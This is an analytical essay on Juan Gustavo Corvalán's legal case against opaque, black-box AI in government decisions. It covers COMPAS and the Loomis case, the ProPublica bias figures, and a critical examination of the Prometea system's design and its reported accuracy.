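# Juan Gustavo Corvalán's case for white-box, explainable AI in government

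## Who is Juan Gustavo Corvalán, and what are black-box and white-box systems?

Juan Gustavo Corvalán is an Argentine administrative lawyer who writes about how courts and public bodies use artificial intelligence. He argues that where fundamental rights such as health or liberty are at stake, the state may not use an AI system if nobody can explain how it reaches its results. He also helps to build AI for the state, so readers can check his legal theory against a working system. From 2017 he led the development of Prometea at the Public Prosecutor's Office of the City of Buenos Aires. The program drafts legal documents and predicts how a case should be resolved.

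### Career and writings

Corvalán came to AI from public law. When *Inteligencia artificial* (2018) appeared in the Brazilian journal *Revista de Investigações Constitucionais*, he was professor of administrative law at the University of Buenos Aires and a judge in the city's administrative and tax jurisdiction. He was also serving as deputy prosecutor general for the same subjects before the city's highest court. That office writes legal opinions (*dictámenes*) on the appeals that reach the court, 912 of them in 2016, excluding criminal matters. It kept templates for recurring subjects such as housing, and he set out to automate this work.

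Corvalán (2020) signed *Prometea*, his English-language paper on the system, as co-director of the Innovation and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (IALAB) at the University of Buenos Aires law school. He gives IALAB and the prosecutor's office joint credit for the system. Jurists from IALAB have also worked with jurists from the Universidad del Rosario on AI systems for Colombia's Constitutional Court and Council of State, according to Sierra Cadena's *Implementación de la Inteligencia Artificial en las Altas Cortes de Colombia*. A profile in Cutral Co al Instante, a news site from Corvalán's home town in Patagonia, names him as director of the laboratory and says he has a master's degree in AI. The profile is undated, so it doesn't establish which posts he holds in 2026.

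Corvalán objects to black boxes but wants more AI in government. The same profile quotes him as calling the rejection and denial of AI "the worst thing we can do as a society". Wierzba (2025), a private-law professor at the same university, counts him among the leading promoters of generative AI (models such as ChatGPT that produce new text from patterns learned in very large collections of data) in law, and reports that he links it to a "new renaissance".

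Corvalán developed the argument over a few months in 2017. He published two short pieces on AI and human rights in July and, on 30 August, a column for the news site Infobae on the danger of AI as an "oracle" of the criminal justice system. He made the full case on 29 September in the law journal *La Ley*, in *La primera inteligencia artificial predictiva al servicio de la Justicia* (2017). The 2018 article repeats most of that text, including the list of legal principles, and Corvalán calls the article a short sample of a forthcoming book. Although it was published later, it describes the system at an earlier stage. Its journal received the manuscript on 20 September 2017, and the article presents Prometea's predictive function as work in progress, while the *La Ley* version reports that the function had begun to work a few days earlier.

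After that, Corvalán turned from setting out principles to describing how AI was used. In *Inteligencia artificial y trabajo*, written almost two years into the work on Prometea, he and Palumbo describe how automation changed the daily tasks of the prosecutor's staff and present AI as "augmented intelligence" in the service of rights. The 2020 paper mostly reports results. It returns to explainability in a short passage headed "Avoiding Black Boxes", much of which closely translates the 2017 transparency principle, and his position on this point had not changed in those three years.

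Corvalán does not use the phrase "white box" (*caja blanca*) in the 2017, 2018 or 2020 texts. In the first two, he attacks black boxes (*cajas negras*) and stresses the importance of the Explainable AI movement. In the third, he writes of "prediction without black boxes" and of algorithms that are "traceable". "White box" is a convenient label for his position because engineers already use it for the opposite of a black box.

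### A benefit claim decided two ways

Suppose a city pays a housing benefit to people who earn less than a set amount, own no home and have lived in the city for two years. A woman applies, and the city rejects her application.

In the first version of this case, the office uses an expert system, a program that follows rules written by people who know the field. The program checks her income, then her property, then her residence. She passes the first two tests but fails the last because her file shows nineteen months in the city. Anyone can retrace these steps by hand. If the file is wrong and she has an old lease to prove it, she knows what to contest. This is a white box, a system whose steps from input to result a person can follow and check. The rules may still be harsh, or even unlawful, but a court can see what they are.

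The office might instead train a neural network on ten thousand past claims that officials had already marked as granted or refused. (Training on examples that people have labelled with the right answer is called supervised learning.) During training, the program adjusts many thousands of internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs match the officials' decisions as closely as possible. To decide the new claim, it turns the form into numbers, combines them with the weights over several layers of calculation, and produces a score of 0.38. This is below the cut-off of 0.5, so the office refuses the claim. A technician can print every multiplication, but no single weight stands for residence or income, and the printout does not show whether the score depended on a lawful criterion or on, say, the applicant's neighbourhood.

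That is a black box, which Corvalán defines as a computational tool whose inputs and results one understands, but not the procedure that connects them. He identifies two obstacles to understanding that procedure. The first is that a developer may keep the code secret as commercial property, which disclosure would fix. The second is that in the most advanced systems, and often in neural networks, he holds that even a developer willing to open the code has no technical way to establish step by step how the system reached its result. The technician's printout qualifies this a little, since the steps exist and a machine can record them, but a person can't follow them as reasoning.

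A program can learn from examples without being a black box. For instance, it may learn that certain words in past rulings go with certain outcomes, and then show those words to the user. Corvalán describes Prometea in roughly these terms.

Three of his requirements are easy to confuse. *Transparency*, as he uses the word, means that a person can obtain an "understandable explanation" of the criteria behind a result. For *traceability*, he borrows a definition from the quality standard ISO 8402, the ability to trace a thing's history through recorded indications, and also requires a step-by-step account of what the system does from the beginning of a process to its end. *Explainability* is the ability to state in ordinary language which factors a system relied on and how it weighed them. The housing benefit example below illustrates each one.

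| Requirement | Claim decided by written rules | Claim decided by the neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | The applicant can obtain the criteria and see which one she failed | The office can hand over code and training data, but no intelligible criteria come with them |
| Traceability | A log lists each test, the figure used and the outcome | A log lists calculations that correspond to no legal test |
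| Explainability | "You have lived here for nineteen months; the rule asks for twenty-four" | The office can report the score and the cut-off, but not the factors or their weight |

Transparency and explainability are closely related for Corvalán because he defines transparency by the availability of an explanation. Cerrillo and Velasco (2025) separate the two more sharply. They observe that people often use the words interchangeably, even in technical documents, although in law they differ in scope and respond to different demands. Páez (2025), in *Transparencia, explicabilidad y confianza en los sistemas de aprendizaje automático*, points out that there is no standard definition of a transparent algorithm. Under Corvalán's definition, an office that published the entire code of its neural network would still not meet the transparency requirement, because an applicant could not work out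 the criteria from the code.

### The duty to give reasons

Corvalán considers a music service that recommends songs quite different from an algorithm that predicts illness or helps decide whether a prisoner gets parole. The difference matters most when the state acts, because the state owes people reasons for its decisions. Argentina's national administrative procedure law, Law 19.549, makes a concrete statement of reasons an essential requirement of an administrative act, and the country's Civil and Commercial Code requires judges to give reasonably grounded decisions.

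To show what this duty means, Corvalán gives the example of a dispute over a debt of twenty thousand pesos. The judge rules that nothing is owed and explains that various factors entered into the analysis, but does not say how they were evaluated. Corvalán writes that this would be a typical *sentencia arbitraria* (arbitrary ruling), a term in Argentine law for judgments so poorly grounded that a higher court can annul them. Like the woman whose score was 0.38, the loser in this example was not given reasons and can appeal only against the result.

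He adds in a footnote that legal systems differ on this point. Juries in the English-speaking world reach verdicts without giving reasons, so his argument depends on a legal tradition that requires reasons. Within that tradition, he concludes that Argentina's constitution and human rights treaties rule out using opaque tools to help decide parole. His example of an imaginary judge does not fully support this conclusion. That judge conceals the reasoning behind the ruling, but a judge who consults an unexplained risk score can still write out reasons for the final decision. To make his case against black boxes, Corvalán has to show separately that the duty to give reasons applies to the tool as well as the judge.

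### Human dignity and the two sides of AI

Corvalán places the duty to give reasons within what he calls the "human rights model". In this model, international treaties oblige states to make rights effective, and those rights rest on human dignity, which he connects directly with equality and with the protection of minorities and the weakest. He derives from dignity a "digital dignity" for people in the digital world, and then three narrower categories: algorithmic dignity, algorithmic identity and algorithmic vulnerability. He only names these three categories, leaving their content to future publications in both the 2017 and the 2018 article. He also concedes, following the political theorist Charles Beitz, that finding a single foundation for human rights is not plausible. He therefore takes dignity from treaties as a legal starting point and does not try to prove it philosophically.

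Corvalán distinguishes a "luminous side" of AI from a "dark side". The luminous side is the use of AI to make rights effective, above all rights of access. Citizens usually have to find the right government portal, form or office themselves. Corvalán prefers what the computer scientist Tom Gruber called "intelligence at the interface", in which a person speaks or types a request, as in a chat, and the system connects to the relevant databases and carries it out. He expects this to matter most for vulnerable people and people with disabilities. For example, a patient could follow her own medical records through a digital assistant, provided that robust data protection is already in place.

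He goes further and says that technology of this sort, when it serves rights, becomes a right in itself. He cites Law 27.078, known as Argentina Digital, which declares the development of information and communication technologies to be of public interest and refers to a human right to communications. As he summarises it, the law concerns access to communications and related services, and he extends it to AI himself.

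Many of the people Corvalán has in mind are offline. He reports that 1.3 billion people, 17 per cent of the world's population, have no electricity and that 4 billion have no internet connection. He also describes the City of Buenos Aires as having a fully digital administration while some Argentine provinces had not begun to digitize theirs. He argues that the state should work on several problems at once rather than see to basic needs first, because new kinds of rights violation, such as online abuse, spread while it waits. He calls this aim "inclusive innovation". In a summary of his presentation of Prometea to the Organization of American States, he applies the same idea to public employees. He calls some of them "digitally vulnerable" because of their age or lack of training, and he wants automation to take over their routine tasks without eliminating their jobs.

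All this described plans more than results. Prometea's first users were the prosecutor's staff. Corvalán considered its extension to vulnerable members of the public the most important aspect of the project, but this had not yet happened when he wrote the 2017 and 2018 articles.

Corvalán begins his discussion of AI's dark side with the possibility that human beings lose control of AI systems. He calls the question extremely complex, places it in the medium and long term, and turns to nearer harms, chiefly discrimination and predictions that nobody can explain. He still quotes one of the Asilomar principles, which AI researchers and other signatories endorsed in 2017, on the need to plan for catastrophic and existential risks in proportion to their expected impact. He also includes the lack of a secure "off button" or other means of containment, along with opacity and discrimination, among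 the conditions that would bar an AI system from decisions affecting fundamental rights.

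## Why does he reject black boxes where rights are at stake, and what does he require instead?

Corvalán argues that the risk-scoring software some criminal courts use has the same defect as the judge in the debt dispute, because it produces a score without explaining in human language how it weighed the factors. Removing race and gender from the system would not be enough, since it would still have to explain its results. In 2017 and 2018, he therefore wrote that courts could not yet use AI to help decide parole.

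The argument is still weak where it moves from the software to the judge, because a judge can give reasons for a decision even after consulting an unexplained score. The outcome of the court case that Corvalán cites depended largely on whether those reasons are enough.

### COMPAS and the Loomis case

Corvalán's main example is COMPAS, made by the US company Northpointe (now equivant). COMPAS rates a defendant's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10 by comparing the defendant with a reference group.

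Wisconsin prosecutors accused Eric Loomis of being the driver in a drive-by shooting. He denied any part in it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. COMPAS rated him a high risk on all three of its scales. The trial judge mentioned the rating when ruling out probation, and sentenced Loomis to six years in prison followed by five under supervision. Loomis appealed, arguing that he could not challenge a secret formula and that the formula took his gender into account. The Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against him in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) and allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores within limits. Judges may not use a score to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and they must set out other factors that independently support the sentence. Corvalán cites the case for Loomis's complaint about gender but does not mention that the court rejected it.

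Requiring independent reasons is the best available answer to Corvalán. But the judge did not need the score if the other factors fully justify the sentence, and if the score changed the sentence, part of the sentence has no explanation. The trial judge in Loomis's case said that the sentence would have been exactly the same without COMPAS. *Machine Bias*, an investigation by the US news organisation ProPublica, describes another Wisconsin case, in which Paul Zilly had stolen a lawnmower and some tools. Both sides had agreed on a year in county jail, but the judge saw Zilly's COMPAS scores, rejected the deal and imposed two years in state prison. On appeal the judge cut this to eighteen months and said that this would probably have been the original sentence without COMPAS, which means the scores had added about six months.

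Páez cites studies in which people seldom went against an algorithm's recommendation and anchored their own judgement to its output. These findings support Corvalán in extending the duty to give reasons from the judge to the tool, at least where the score affects the outcome, though an appeal court will often be unable to tell whether it did.

Human judges are opaque too, so one could object that Corvalán asks more of software than of people. He partly concedes this when he notes that common-law juries give no reasons. Páez adds that people often invent false reasons for what they have done, and he cites Zerilli and colleagues, who worry that critics hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard. A good reply, which Corvalán does not make, is that the duty to give reasons requires judges to write down reasons that a higher court can test against the law and the evidence, not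 to report what went on in their heads. The objection therefore does little to weaken his demand for stated criteria. It is more of a problem for his demand for a step-by-step trace, because nobody asks a judge for one.

### What the figures on COMPAS show

Corvalán takes his figures on COMPAS from ProPublica, which obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. Its reporters checked who faced new charges over the next two years. Only 20 per cent of the people whom COMPAS had marked as likely to commit a violent crime did so. Of those marked as likely to commit a crime of any kind, 61 per cent did. The scores therefore had some predictive value, since about 45 per cent of the whole sample reoffended.

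Corvalán also reports that the errors differed by race. The rates in the table come from ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* or are calculated from its counts. "Higher risk" means a medium or high score.

| Broward County, two-year follow-up | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all defendants who reoffended | 51% | 39% |
| Share of non-reoffenders whom COMPAS had rated higher risk | 45% | 23% |
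| Share of reoffenders whom COMPAS had rated low risk | 28% | 48% |
| Share of those rated higher risk who reoffended | 63% | 59% |

The developer, equivant, rejected the charge of bias in its *Response to ProPublica*. It argued that the reporters had ignored the two groups' different rates of reoffending, and that its scales were equally accurate for both. Corvalán mentions this reply only in a footnote, as a claim that ProPublica made technical errors.

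The company relies on a comparison like the one in the table's last row, where a higher-risk rating means roughly the same thing for a black defendant as for a white one. ProPublica relies on the two middle rows. When one group reoffends more often, a score that means the same for both groups will usually wrongly rate a larger share of that group's non-reoffenders as higher risk. ProPublica accepted in its answer that the rate of correct predictions was the same for both races, but said the disparity was in the incorrect ones. Whether COMPAS discriminates therefore depends on which measure the law adopts, and Corvalán does not choose one.

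He also repeats the finding from ProPublica's statistical model that, with age, gender and criminal history held constant, black defendants were 45 per cent more likely than white defendants to get a higher score for reoffending of any kind, and 77 per cent more likely for violent reoffending. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) dispute this in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*. ProPublica's model assumed that COMPAS scores fall with age in a straight line, but they found signs that the scores do not. Once they subtracted their estimate of the age effect, the scores did not necessarily depend on race. Their criticism applies to the 45 and 77 per cent figures, not to the error rates in the table.

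Corvalán writes that some predictive systems in the United States have source code that takes race and gender into account, and he gives COMPAS as his example. He is right about gender, but his sources do not support the claim about race. ProPublica reports that COMPAS draws on 137 questions and that race is not one of them. Race can still affect the result indirectly, through items that can correlate with it, such as poverty and joblessness. Tim Brennan, who co-founded Northpointe, told ProPublica that leaving out such items makes a score less accurate. When Loomis asked the US Supreme Court to hear his case, he did allege that COMPAS used race, according to SCOTUSblog's *Loomis v. Wisconsin* page, but the court declined in June 2017 and never examined the allegation.

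### Secret formulas and untraceable methods

Corvalán identifies two causes of opacity, trade secrecy and methods that nobody can trace even when the code is open. Only secrecy clearly applies to COMPAS. The Wisconsin Supreme Court noted that Northpointe treated the formula as a trade secret and would not disclose how it weighed the factors. The formula seems fairly simple. According to Rudin and colleagues, the company's documentation describes a weighted sum of two age variables and several subscales, and COMPAS is not a product of modern machine learning. In its *Official Response to Science Advances*, equivant said that the risk score has only six inputs and that most of the 137 items serve to assess a defendant's needs. Páez calls this kind of opacity "legal", as opposed to the "epistemic" opacity of deep neural networks, and treats COMPAS as perhaps its best-known case.

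If equivant published the formula and weights behind COMPAS, a defendant could work through the calculation by hand. COMPAS is therefore good evidence against secret formulas but little evidence against neural networks, so Corvalán's case against neural networks has to rest only on the duty to give reasons.

The facts strongly support his case against secrecy. The Wisconsin justices thought it important that Loomis could check the 21 questions and answers in his report, but that check would not reveal a miscalculated score or a wrong description of the formula. Rudin and colleagues found people with long criminal records and low scores, and could not tell whether the cause was bad data, a mistake in the calculation or the formula working as intended. They also found evidence that the company had wrongly described how the formula uses age.

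Corvalán's legal basis is weaker. He accepts trade secrecy for commercial uses such as advertising and online sales, but holds that a company can't invoke it where human dignity is at stake. For this he cites Article 13.2(a) of the American Convention on Human Rights, which allows limits on free expression, in the form of legal liability, to protect the rights and reputations of others. The article does not mention trade secrets. Loomis argued more directly that he had a right to be sentenced on accurate information. The Wisconsin justices accepted that defendants have this right, but did not think using COMPAS had violated it.

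A ban on untraceable methods may also reduce accuracy. If a neural network predicts better than a readable formula, the formula will give wrong results for some people whom the network would have judged correctly. Cynthia Rudin gave the best-known reply in 2019, urging developers to stop explaining black-box models for high-stakes decisions and to use interpretable models instead, meaning models that people can read directly. Her earlier paper with Wang and Coker cites studies on several datasets, including one from Broward County, in which simple models predicted reoffending as accurately as black boxes. These models use little more than age and the number of past crimes, and are simple enough for a judge to memorise.

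Writing in 2025, Páez disagrees, arguing that there is generally a trade-off between accuracy and transparency, and that giving up accuracy could seriously harm the people a system is meant to serve. He gives no measurements to support this, and for criminal risk scores the studies that Rudin and colleagues cite are evidence against such a trade-off. His objection has more force in medicine. A readable formula works well when the inputs are a few meaningful quantities such as age, but an X-ray consists of pixels that mean nothing on their own. Corvalán applies the same rule to health as to liberty, and does not discuss what he would do if the opaque system made the better diagnosis.

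### Four grounds for refusing a system

Corvalán sets out his prohibitions under the principle of precaution, which he borrows from environmental law. Prevention deals with risks that people have already verified. Precaution deals with potential risks, where science cannot establish that a technology is safe. He would not allow an AI system to affect fundamental rights such as health, liberty, equality or security in these circumstances:

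1. The source code is closed, or the system is a black box.
2. Nobody can trace the algorithm's steps.
3. Nobody can guarantee an "off button" or another secure means of containing the system.
4. At any stage of design, development or use, the system turns out to rely on distinctions that violate equality and non-discrimination.

He does not say whether one of these is enough. It must be for his conclusion about parole to hold, since nobody has suggested that a court would be unable to switch COMPAS off. On this reading, the first condition is strict enough to exclude a simple, accurate formula whose vendor explained every result but kept the code secret.

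Corvalán's fourth condition, which he calls a kind of "algorithmic suspect category", is harder to apply than it looks. He objects to systems that take gender into account, while the Wisconsin justices held that using gender made COMPAS more accurate and so benefited defendants too. ProPublica's data give the justices some support. Broward County did not use the separate test that Northpointe offered for women, and 47.5 per cent of the women whom COMPAS rated high risk reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2 per cent of the men. The same rating overstated the women's risk. A strict ban on gender as an input could therefore produce the unequal treatment that Corvalán wants to prevent. He forbids distinctions that *violate* equality, which leaves room for an exception, but he does not say when one would apply.

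### What a lawful system must offer

Corvalán's other principles describe what an acceptable system must provide. The vaguest is *algorithmic self-determination*. People increasingly base their decisions on information that reaches them through AI, so he wants states to protect their freedom to choose and their right to know. In practice he relies on familiar data protection rules, such as the rule that an organisation should collect only the personal data it needs for a defined purpose. For *non-discrimination*, he repeats the list of prohibited grounds in the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, which includes race, sex, language, religion, political opinion and economic position.

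*Maximum access* requires the state and other public bodies to give the greatest possible access to how the AI they design or use processes information, including when they work through contractors. Corvalán extends the duty to private organisations that use AI for public purposes or with public funds. He mentions no exceptions, though governments sometimes have reasons for secrecy. Páez describes SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting tax and benefit fraud, whose risk models the government kept secret so that offenders could not adapt to them. Páez finds this unconvincing because people could not change most of the factors in the models. In 2020 a court in The Hague stopped the use of SyRI because it violated the right to private life. Páez is more sympathetic to secrecy for Colombia's Sisbén IV, which estimates incomes to decide who qualifies for subsidies. Applicants supply much of the information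 themselves, so anyone who knew the formula could tailor their answers to it. Maximum access, as Corvalán states it, does not distinguish between these cases.

*Transparency* and *traceability* matter most for black boxes. By itself, Corvalán's transparency principle would let an agency keep its neural network and add a second program to explain each decision afterwards. Corvalán praises the Explainable AI movement, which develops such programs, but does not discuss how reliable they are.

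Páez reviews the evidence and finds serious problems. One common method estimates which parts of the input mattered by altering it slightly and observing how the output changes. But trivial changes to the input, or running the method again, can produce a very different explanation of the same result. Other methods colour the regions of an X-ray that most influenced a diagnosis of pneumonia, but a doctor who sees a red patch over the chest still does not know whether the network responded to a cloudy airway, the outline of the heart or some quirk of the image. Páez also cites Lakkaraju and Bastani, who showed that an explanatory model can reproduce a black box's predictions while using completely different features. In the housing benefit case, an office could sincerely tell the applicant that her short residence counted against her when the network had responded to her neighbourhood.

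Requiring a trace from an AI system is justified, even though nobody asks a judge for one. A judge's written reasons are the official justification for the ruling, and a higher court can overturn the ruling if they do not support it. An explanation added to a neural network is only a guess about what the network did. Corvalán does not accept such a guess, because he requires an account of the system's actual operations from beginning to end. This requirement also rules out most neural networks, because he thinks their steps cannot be established.

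Many official guidelines justify transparency by claiming that it makes people trust AI. Páez finds the evidence mixed and mostly unfavourable. A study of 350 users of automated news services found that explanations increased trust. In other experiments, accurate explanations reduced trust in accurate classifiers, and one team found that this happened mainly when the system was right. These results do little to weaken Corvalán's argument, which depends on what the state owes a person, not on how the person feels about the system. An applicant who trusts the office less after reading its reasons for a refusal may still have understood them.

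### Independent validation

Where fundamental rights are at stake, Corvalán also requires verification, validation and evaluation of the reasoning behind a system's results, including its intermediate results, before the system affects anyone. He explains only verification, which examines how the system is built to check that it is consistent, complete, correct and free of redundancy. He wants human experts to simulate the process as far as possible to find discrepancies. In ordinary engineering usage, validation checks whether the system does what its users need, and evaluation assesses how well it performs in practice.

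An official can verify the housing benefit program that follows written rules. The rules are consistent if no two of them give opposite answers for the same applicant, and complete if they cover every applicant. They are correct if they match the law, for example by requiring twenty-four months of residence when the law does. The official can work through fifty files by hand and compare the results with the program's. A neural network has no such rules to inspect. The official could still compare its results with decisions made by hand, but could not check its reasoning, which is what Corvalán wants checked.

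His most practical proposal is the "principle of impartiality of the validator". The people who design, train or develop an algorithm may not take part in validating it. Public authorities must take part, and the law should require this. He limits the rule to systems that affect people's lives, security, liberty or health. The rule would also apply to Prometea if the city used it for such decisions.

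The history of risk scores supports him well. ProPublica cites a 2013 review of 19 risk assessment methods by Sarah Desmarais and Jay Singh, who found that in most cases only one or two studies had examined whether the method worked, and that the developers had often run those studies. New York State began using COMPAS for people on probation in 2001 but did not publish a full statistical evaluation until 2012, and that evaluation did not look at racial differences. Wisconsin had not completed its own validation study when its Supreme Court ruled against Loomis.

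An independent validator also needs access to the system. Rudin and colleagues were independent of Northpointe, but without the formula they could only conjecture about how COMPAS used age. Not everything has to be public, however. Páez describes a proposal by Langenkamp and colleagues for confidential reports on a model's purpose, data, performance and intended use. These reports could serve as evidence if someone later accused a company of failing to guard against discrimination. Such confidential access could satisfy Corvalán's rule on impartial validators while protecting a company's trade secrets. But it would not meet his first condition, which excludes closed code altogether, and a defendant like Loomis still could not check the score.

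## Is Prometea a working example of white-box AI?

Corvalán cites Prometea as proof that a public body can use AI without black boxes. The design described in his 2020 paper largely supports his claim that all of Prometea's algorithms are traceable, but the published evidence that its predictions are accurate is much weaker.

### One case through the system

Suppose a housing benefit dispute reaches the city's highest court, and the prosecutor's office has to write an opinion on it. A staff member types or speaks the case number into a chat window. Prometea searches more than 300,000 documents in online court portals for the lower courts' rulings in the case, then compares their text with its database of past cases. When it finds a match, it drafts an opinion proposing the same solution as in the earlier case. A prosecutor who agrees with the draft need only sign it and send it to the court,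 according to *AI and Inclusion*, a study of Prometea's Colombian successor by the digital rights group Derechos Digitales.

The database started with more than 2,400 judgments and 1,400 of the office's own opinions. The developers grouped these by topic and subtopic and trained the system to recognise the word patterns typical of each group. Corvalán names four techniques, some easier to follow than others.

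| Technique | What it does in Prometea | What a person can check |
|---|---|---|
| Expert system | Guides the user through a task and fills in documents according to written rules | Every rule and every answer |
| Supervised learning | Links keywords to outcomes, using rulings that people have labelled | The keywords and the labels |
| Clustering | Groups rulings with similar features | Which rulings are in a group, though not always why |
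| Topic modelling | Finds themes in a set of documents from words that tend to occur together | The main words of each theme, but not easily the calculation behind them |

The supervised learning is unusually readable because people control the keywords. A keyword can be any string of characters that recurs in rulings of the same kind. Prometea suggests candidates, and a legal expert accepts, improves or discards each one. Corvalán compares this exchange to ping-pong. A lawyer can read the resulting list, whereas the neural network in the housing example had only weights.

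Topic modelling is harder to reconcile with his claim that the whole system is traceable. A topic model treats each document as a mixture of themes and calculates how strongly each word belongs to each theme. Corvalán does not explain how much these themes count in a prediction or show a full trace of any case, so readers cannot check the claim from his account.

### Where the time savings come from

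Corvalán reports that with Prometea the office can prepare 1,000 opinions on housing rights in 45 days instead of 174. He also reports 1,440 tax enforcement rulings a month instead of 255, and says the city's civil registry can make a year's 6,000 corrections in two months instead of eight.

Outside authors have reported similar gains. Elsa Estévez, Sebastián Linares Lejarraga and Pablo Fillottrani studied Prometea for the Inter-American Development Bank in 2020. They found that the time for a public tender fell from 90 minutes to one minute, and that housing cases involving third parties took 42 days instead of 190. Requesting a trial took 38 days instead of 167.

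Most of these savings probably come from automated drafting. Tender documents need no prediction of how a court will rule, and Derechos Digitales reports that the city's criminal prosecutors use Prometea without its predictive function. Rules and templates are the part of the system that is most clearly white-box, so the savings support Corvalán's view that a state can automate a lot of work without opaque AI, though they don't measure whether the opinions were right.

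Corvalán's main accuracy figure is a 96 per cent success rate in predicting the solution to housing, education and employment cases in under 20 seconds. He does not say how many cases this covers or what counts as a success. If success means that prosecutors accepted the draft, the figure measures how well Prometea imitates the office whose opinions it learned from, not whether the court agreed. Other sources now repeat the figure as fact, including the Blavatnik School of Government's *Argentina*, part of an Oxford survey of AI in criminal justice.

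### The traffic-accident experiment

Corvalán describes only one test in enough detail to examine. People who sue after a traffic accident must show a causal link between what the defendant did and the damage they suffered. The link breaks if the victim, a third party or an unforeseeable event caused the accident, and the victim may then lose the right to compensation. Corvalán's team wanted Prometea to detect whether the link was broken.

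The team worked with 400 rulings from first-instance courts. Lawyers analysed a first sample, looked for patterns that marked an intact or a broken link, and grouped the rulings by factual situation. Programmers turned this analysis into code, and a first test gave 81.4 per cent correct answers. The team then refined the keywords on a larger sample and reached 96.5 per cent, or 83 of 86 rulings. These rulings apparently came from the Province of Buenos Aires, a separate jurisdiction from the city. Prometea scored 73.3 per cent on 258 rulings from the City of Buenos Aires.

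These scores mean little without the base rate, the share of rulings in which the link held. Corvalán reports base rates but does not compare them with his results. For comparison, the last column below shows how a program would have done if it had always answered "link intact".

| Test | Prometea | Always "link intact" |
|---|---|---|
| Province, first test | 81.4% | 70.9% |
| Province, after refinement | 96.5% | 70.9% |
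| City | 73.3% | 90.7% |
| Live test, traffic cases only | 15 of 16 | 15 or 16 of 16 |

In the Province, Prometea clearly beat the constant answer. But Corvalán does not say whether the team kept the 86 rulings apart from those it used to build the system, and the percentages suggest that it did not. He says the first test covered the "total universe" of rulings. Its score of 81.4 per cent matches 70 correct answers out of 86, and the Province's base rate of 70.9 per cent matches 61 out of 86. The 86 were therefore probably all the Province rulings the team had, including those its lawyers read to choose the keywords. If so, the 96.5 per cent partly measures how well the keywords fit the texts they came from.

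The City rulings are a better test because, according to Corvalán, the team had not trained Prometea on them. Always answering that the link was intact would probably have been right about 17 percentage points more often than Prometea was on these rulings. The City's base rate matches 234 intact links out of 258, which leaves 24 broken ones. Prometea gave 69 wrong answers, so even if it missed every broken link, at least 45 of its errors must have been on rulings where the link was intact. A judge who relied on such an error could deny compensation to someone entitled to it.

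Corvalán calls the City result very positive for a system without local training, and expects it to score more than 90 per cent once the team has trained it there. Local training may well help, because courts differ in their wording. However, giving the same answer every time already scores more than 90 per cent, so reaching that target would not show that Prometea had learned anything useful. To show that, the team would have to report how many broken links Prometea found and how many intact links it wrongly called broken. Corvalán used ProPublica's breakdown of this kind to criticise COMPAS, but does not give one for Prometea.

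In the live test, the team chose 18 first-instance rulings at random, and Prometea processed them in four minutes. Corvalán counts 17 correct answers, or 94.4 per cent. Two of these were cases unrelated to traffic, which Prometea rightly referred to a person. That is a useful safeguard, but not a prediction about causation. In the other 15 correct answers the causal link was intact, and the remaining answer was wrong, so Prometea did not correctly identify any broken links. At the Province's base rate, 16 traffic rulings would contain four or five broken links on average, and the chance of drawing at most one is about 3 per cent. Whether by luck or for some other reason, the sample hardly tested Prometea's ability to identify broken links, which is the harder part of the task.

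The word "prediction" is also doubtful. Prometea analysed 400 first-instance rulings, in which a judge had normally already decided whether the link held, so it was largely finding a conclusion in a text. Corvalán suggests that appeal judges could use it to check whether a ruling agrees with what appeal courts have said in similar cases, but the experiment included no appeal court rulings.

### What a user learns from the trace

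When Prometea answers a question about a traffic case, it shows the main word patterns behind the answer, for example that the victim's fault broke the causal link. This helps users catch errors. If a judge wrote that the defendant had failed to prove the victim was at fault, a crude keyword match might pick up "victim" and "fault" and wrongly report a broken link. A user who sees the pattern can open the ruling and correct the mistake within a minute, which Loomis could not do with his COMPAS score.

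Still, a word pattern is not a legal reason. In law, the victim's conduct, as shown by the evidence, breaks the causal link, and the words are only a sign that a judge reached that conclusion. Corvalán accepts that Prometea does not understand law. He also suggests that data such as inflation or the price of the dollar could make predictions more efficient. A trace could accurately record that the exchange rate had affected a prediction, but no court could give that as a reason for refusing someone housing.

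Corvalán's best reply is that Prometea does not have to supply the reasons, because a prosecutor reviews the draft and signs an opinion whose arguments the court can test. This works as long as the prosecutor asks whether the new case resembles the old one. Prometea treats the cases as alike once their texts match, although the parties may be disputing whether they are alike. If a housing applicant has a disabled child and nobody has made disability a keyword, the draft might give her reasons that fitted someone else's case. The trace would not reveal the error, because it records the words that matched and not the facts that had no keyword.

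Prometea's keyword matching thus nearly meets Corvalán's requirement of traceability. It only partly meets his requirement of explainability, because a list of the main patterns does not show how much each one counted.

### Public access and outside testing

The tests in Corvalán's 2020 paper would not satisfy his rule on impartial validators, because they come from his own team and he names no outside tester. The development bank's study included outside authors, but its published summary highlights time savings. Universidad del Rosario's *La IA solo debe apoyar las decisiones judiciales no sustituirlas* (2026) relies on that study to call Prometea's results in Argentina beyond objection. The university is not neutral either, because it worked with Corvalán's laboratory on the Colombian project.

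Corvalán's paper also does little to provide maximum access, since it does not direct readers to any published code or audit. The traffic tool has an option that explains how the team trained it, but only users with a password can use it. The Blavatnik School reports that prosecutors must review Prometea's output but need not declare that they have used it, so a person may not know that Prometea helped to draft an opinion and would then have no reason to ask for its trace.

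Sources disagree about who built Prometea. Corvalán credits his laboratory and the prosecutor's office, while the Blavatnik School names a private company, ZTZ Tech Group. The prosecutor's office claimed the development for itself in its *Convenio marco de colaboración*, an agreement to share Prometea with Argentina's provincial high courts, probably signed in February 2020. Under the agreement, neither side may publish joint results without the other's consent. A court that found serious errors in a joint test of Prometea would therefore need permission from the prosecutor's office to tell the public, which seems inconsistent with maximum access.

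### Colombia's trial and PretorIA

In Colombia, anyone can ask a judge for urgent protection of a fundamental right through an action called a *tutela*. Every tutela decision goes to the Constitutional Court for possible review. In 2019 the court received 620,242 case files and issued 404 review rulings. Corvalán visited the court after speaking at a conference in Bogotá in September 2018, and thought Prometea could help with the overload.

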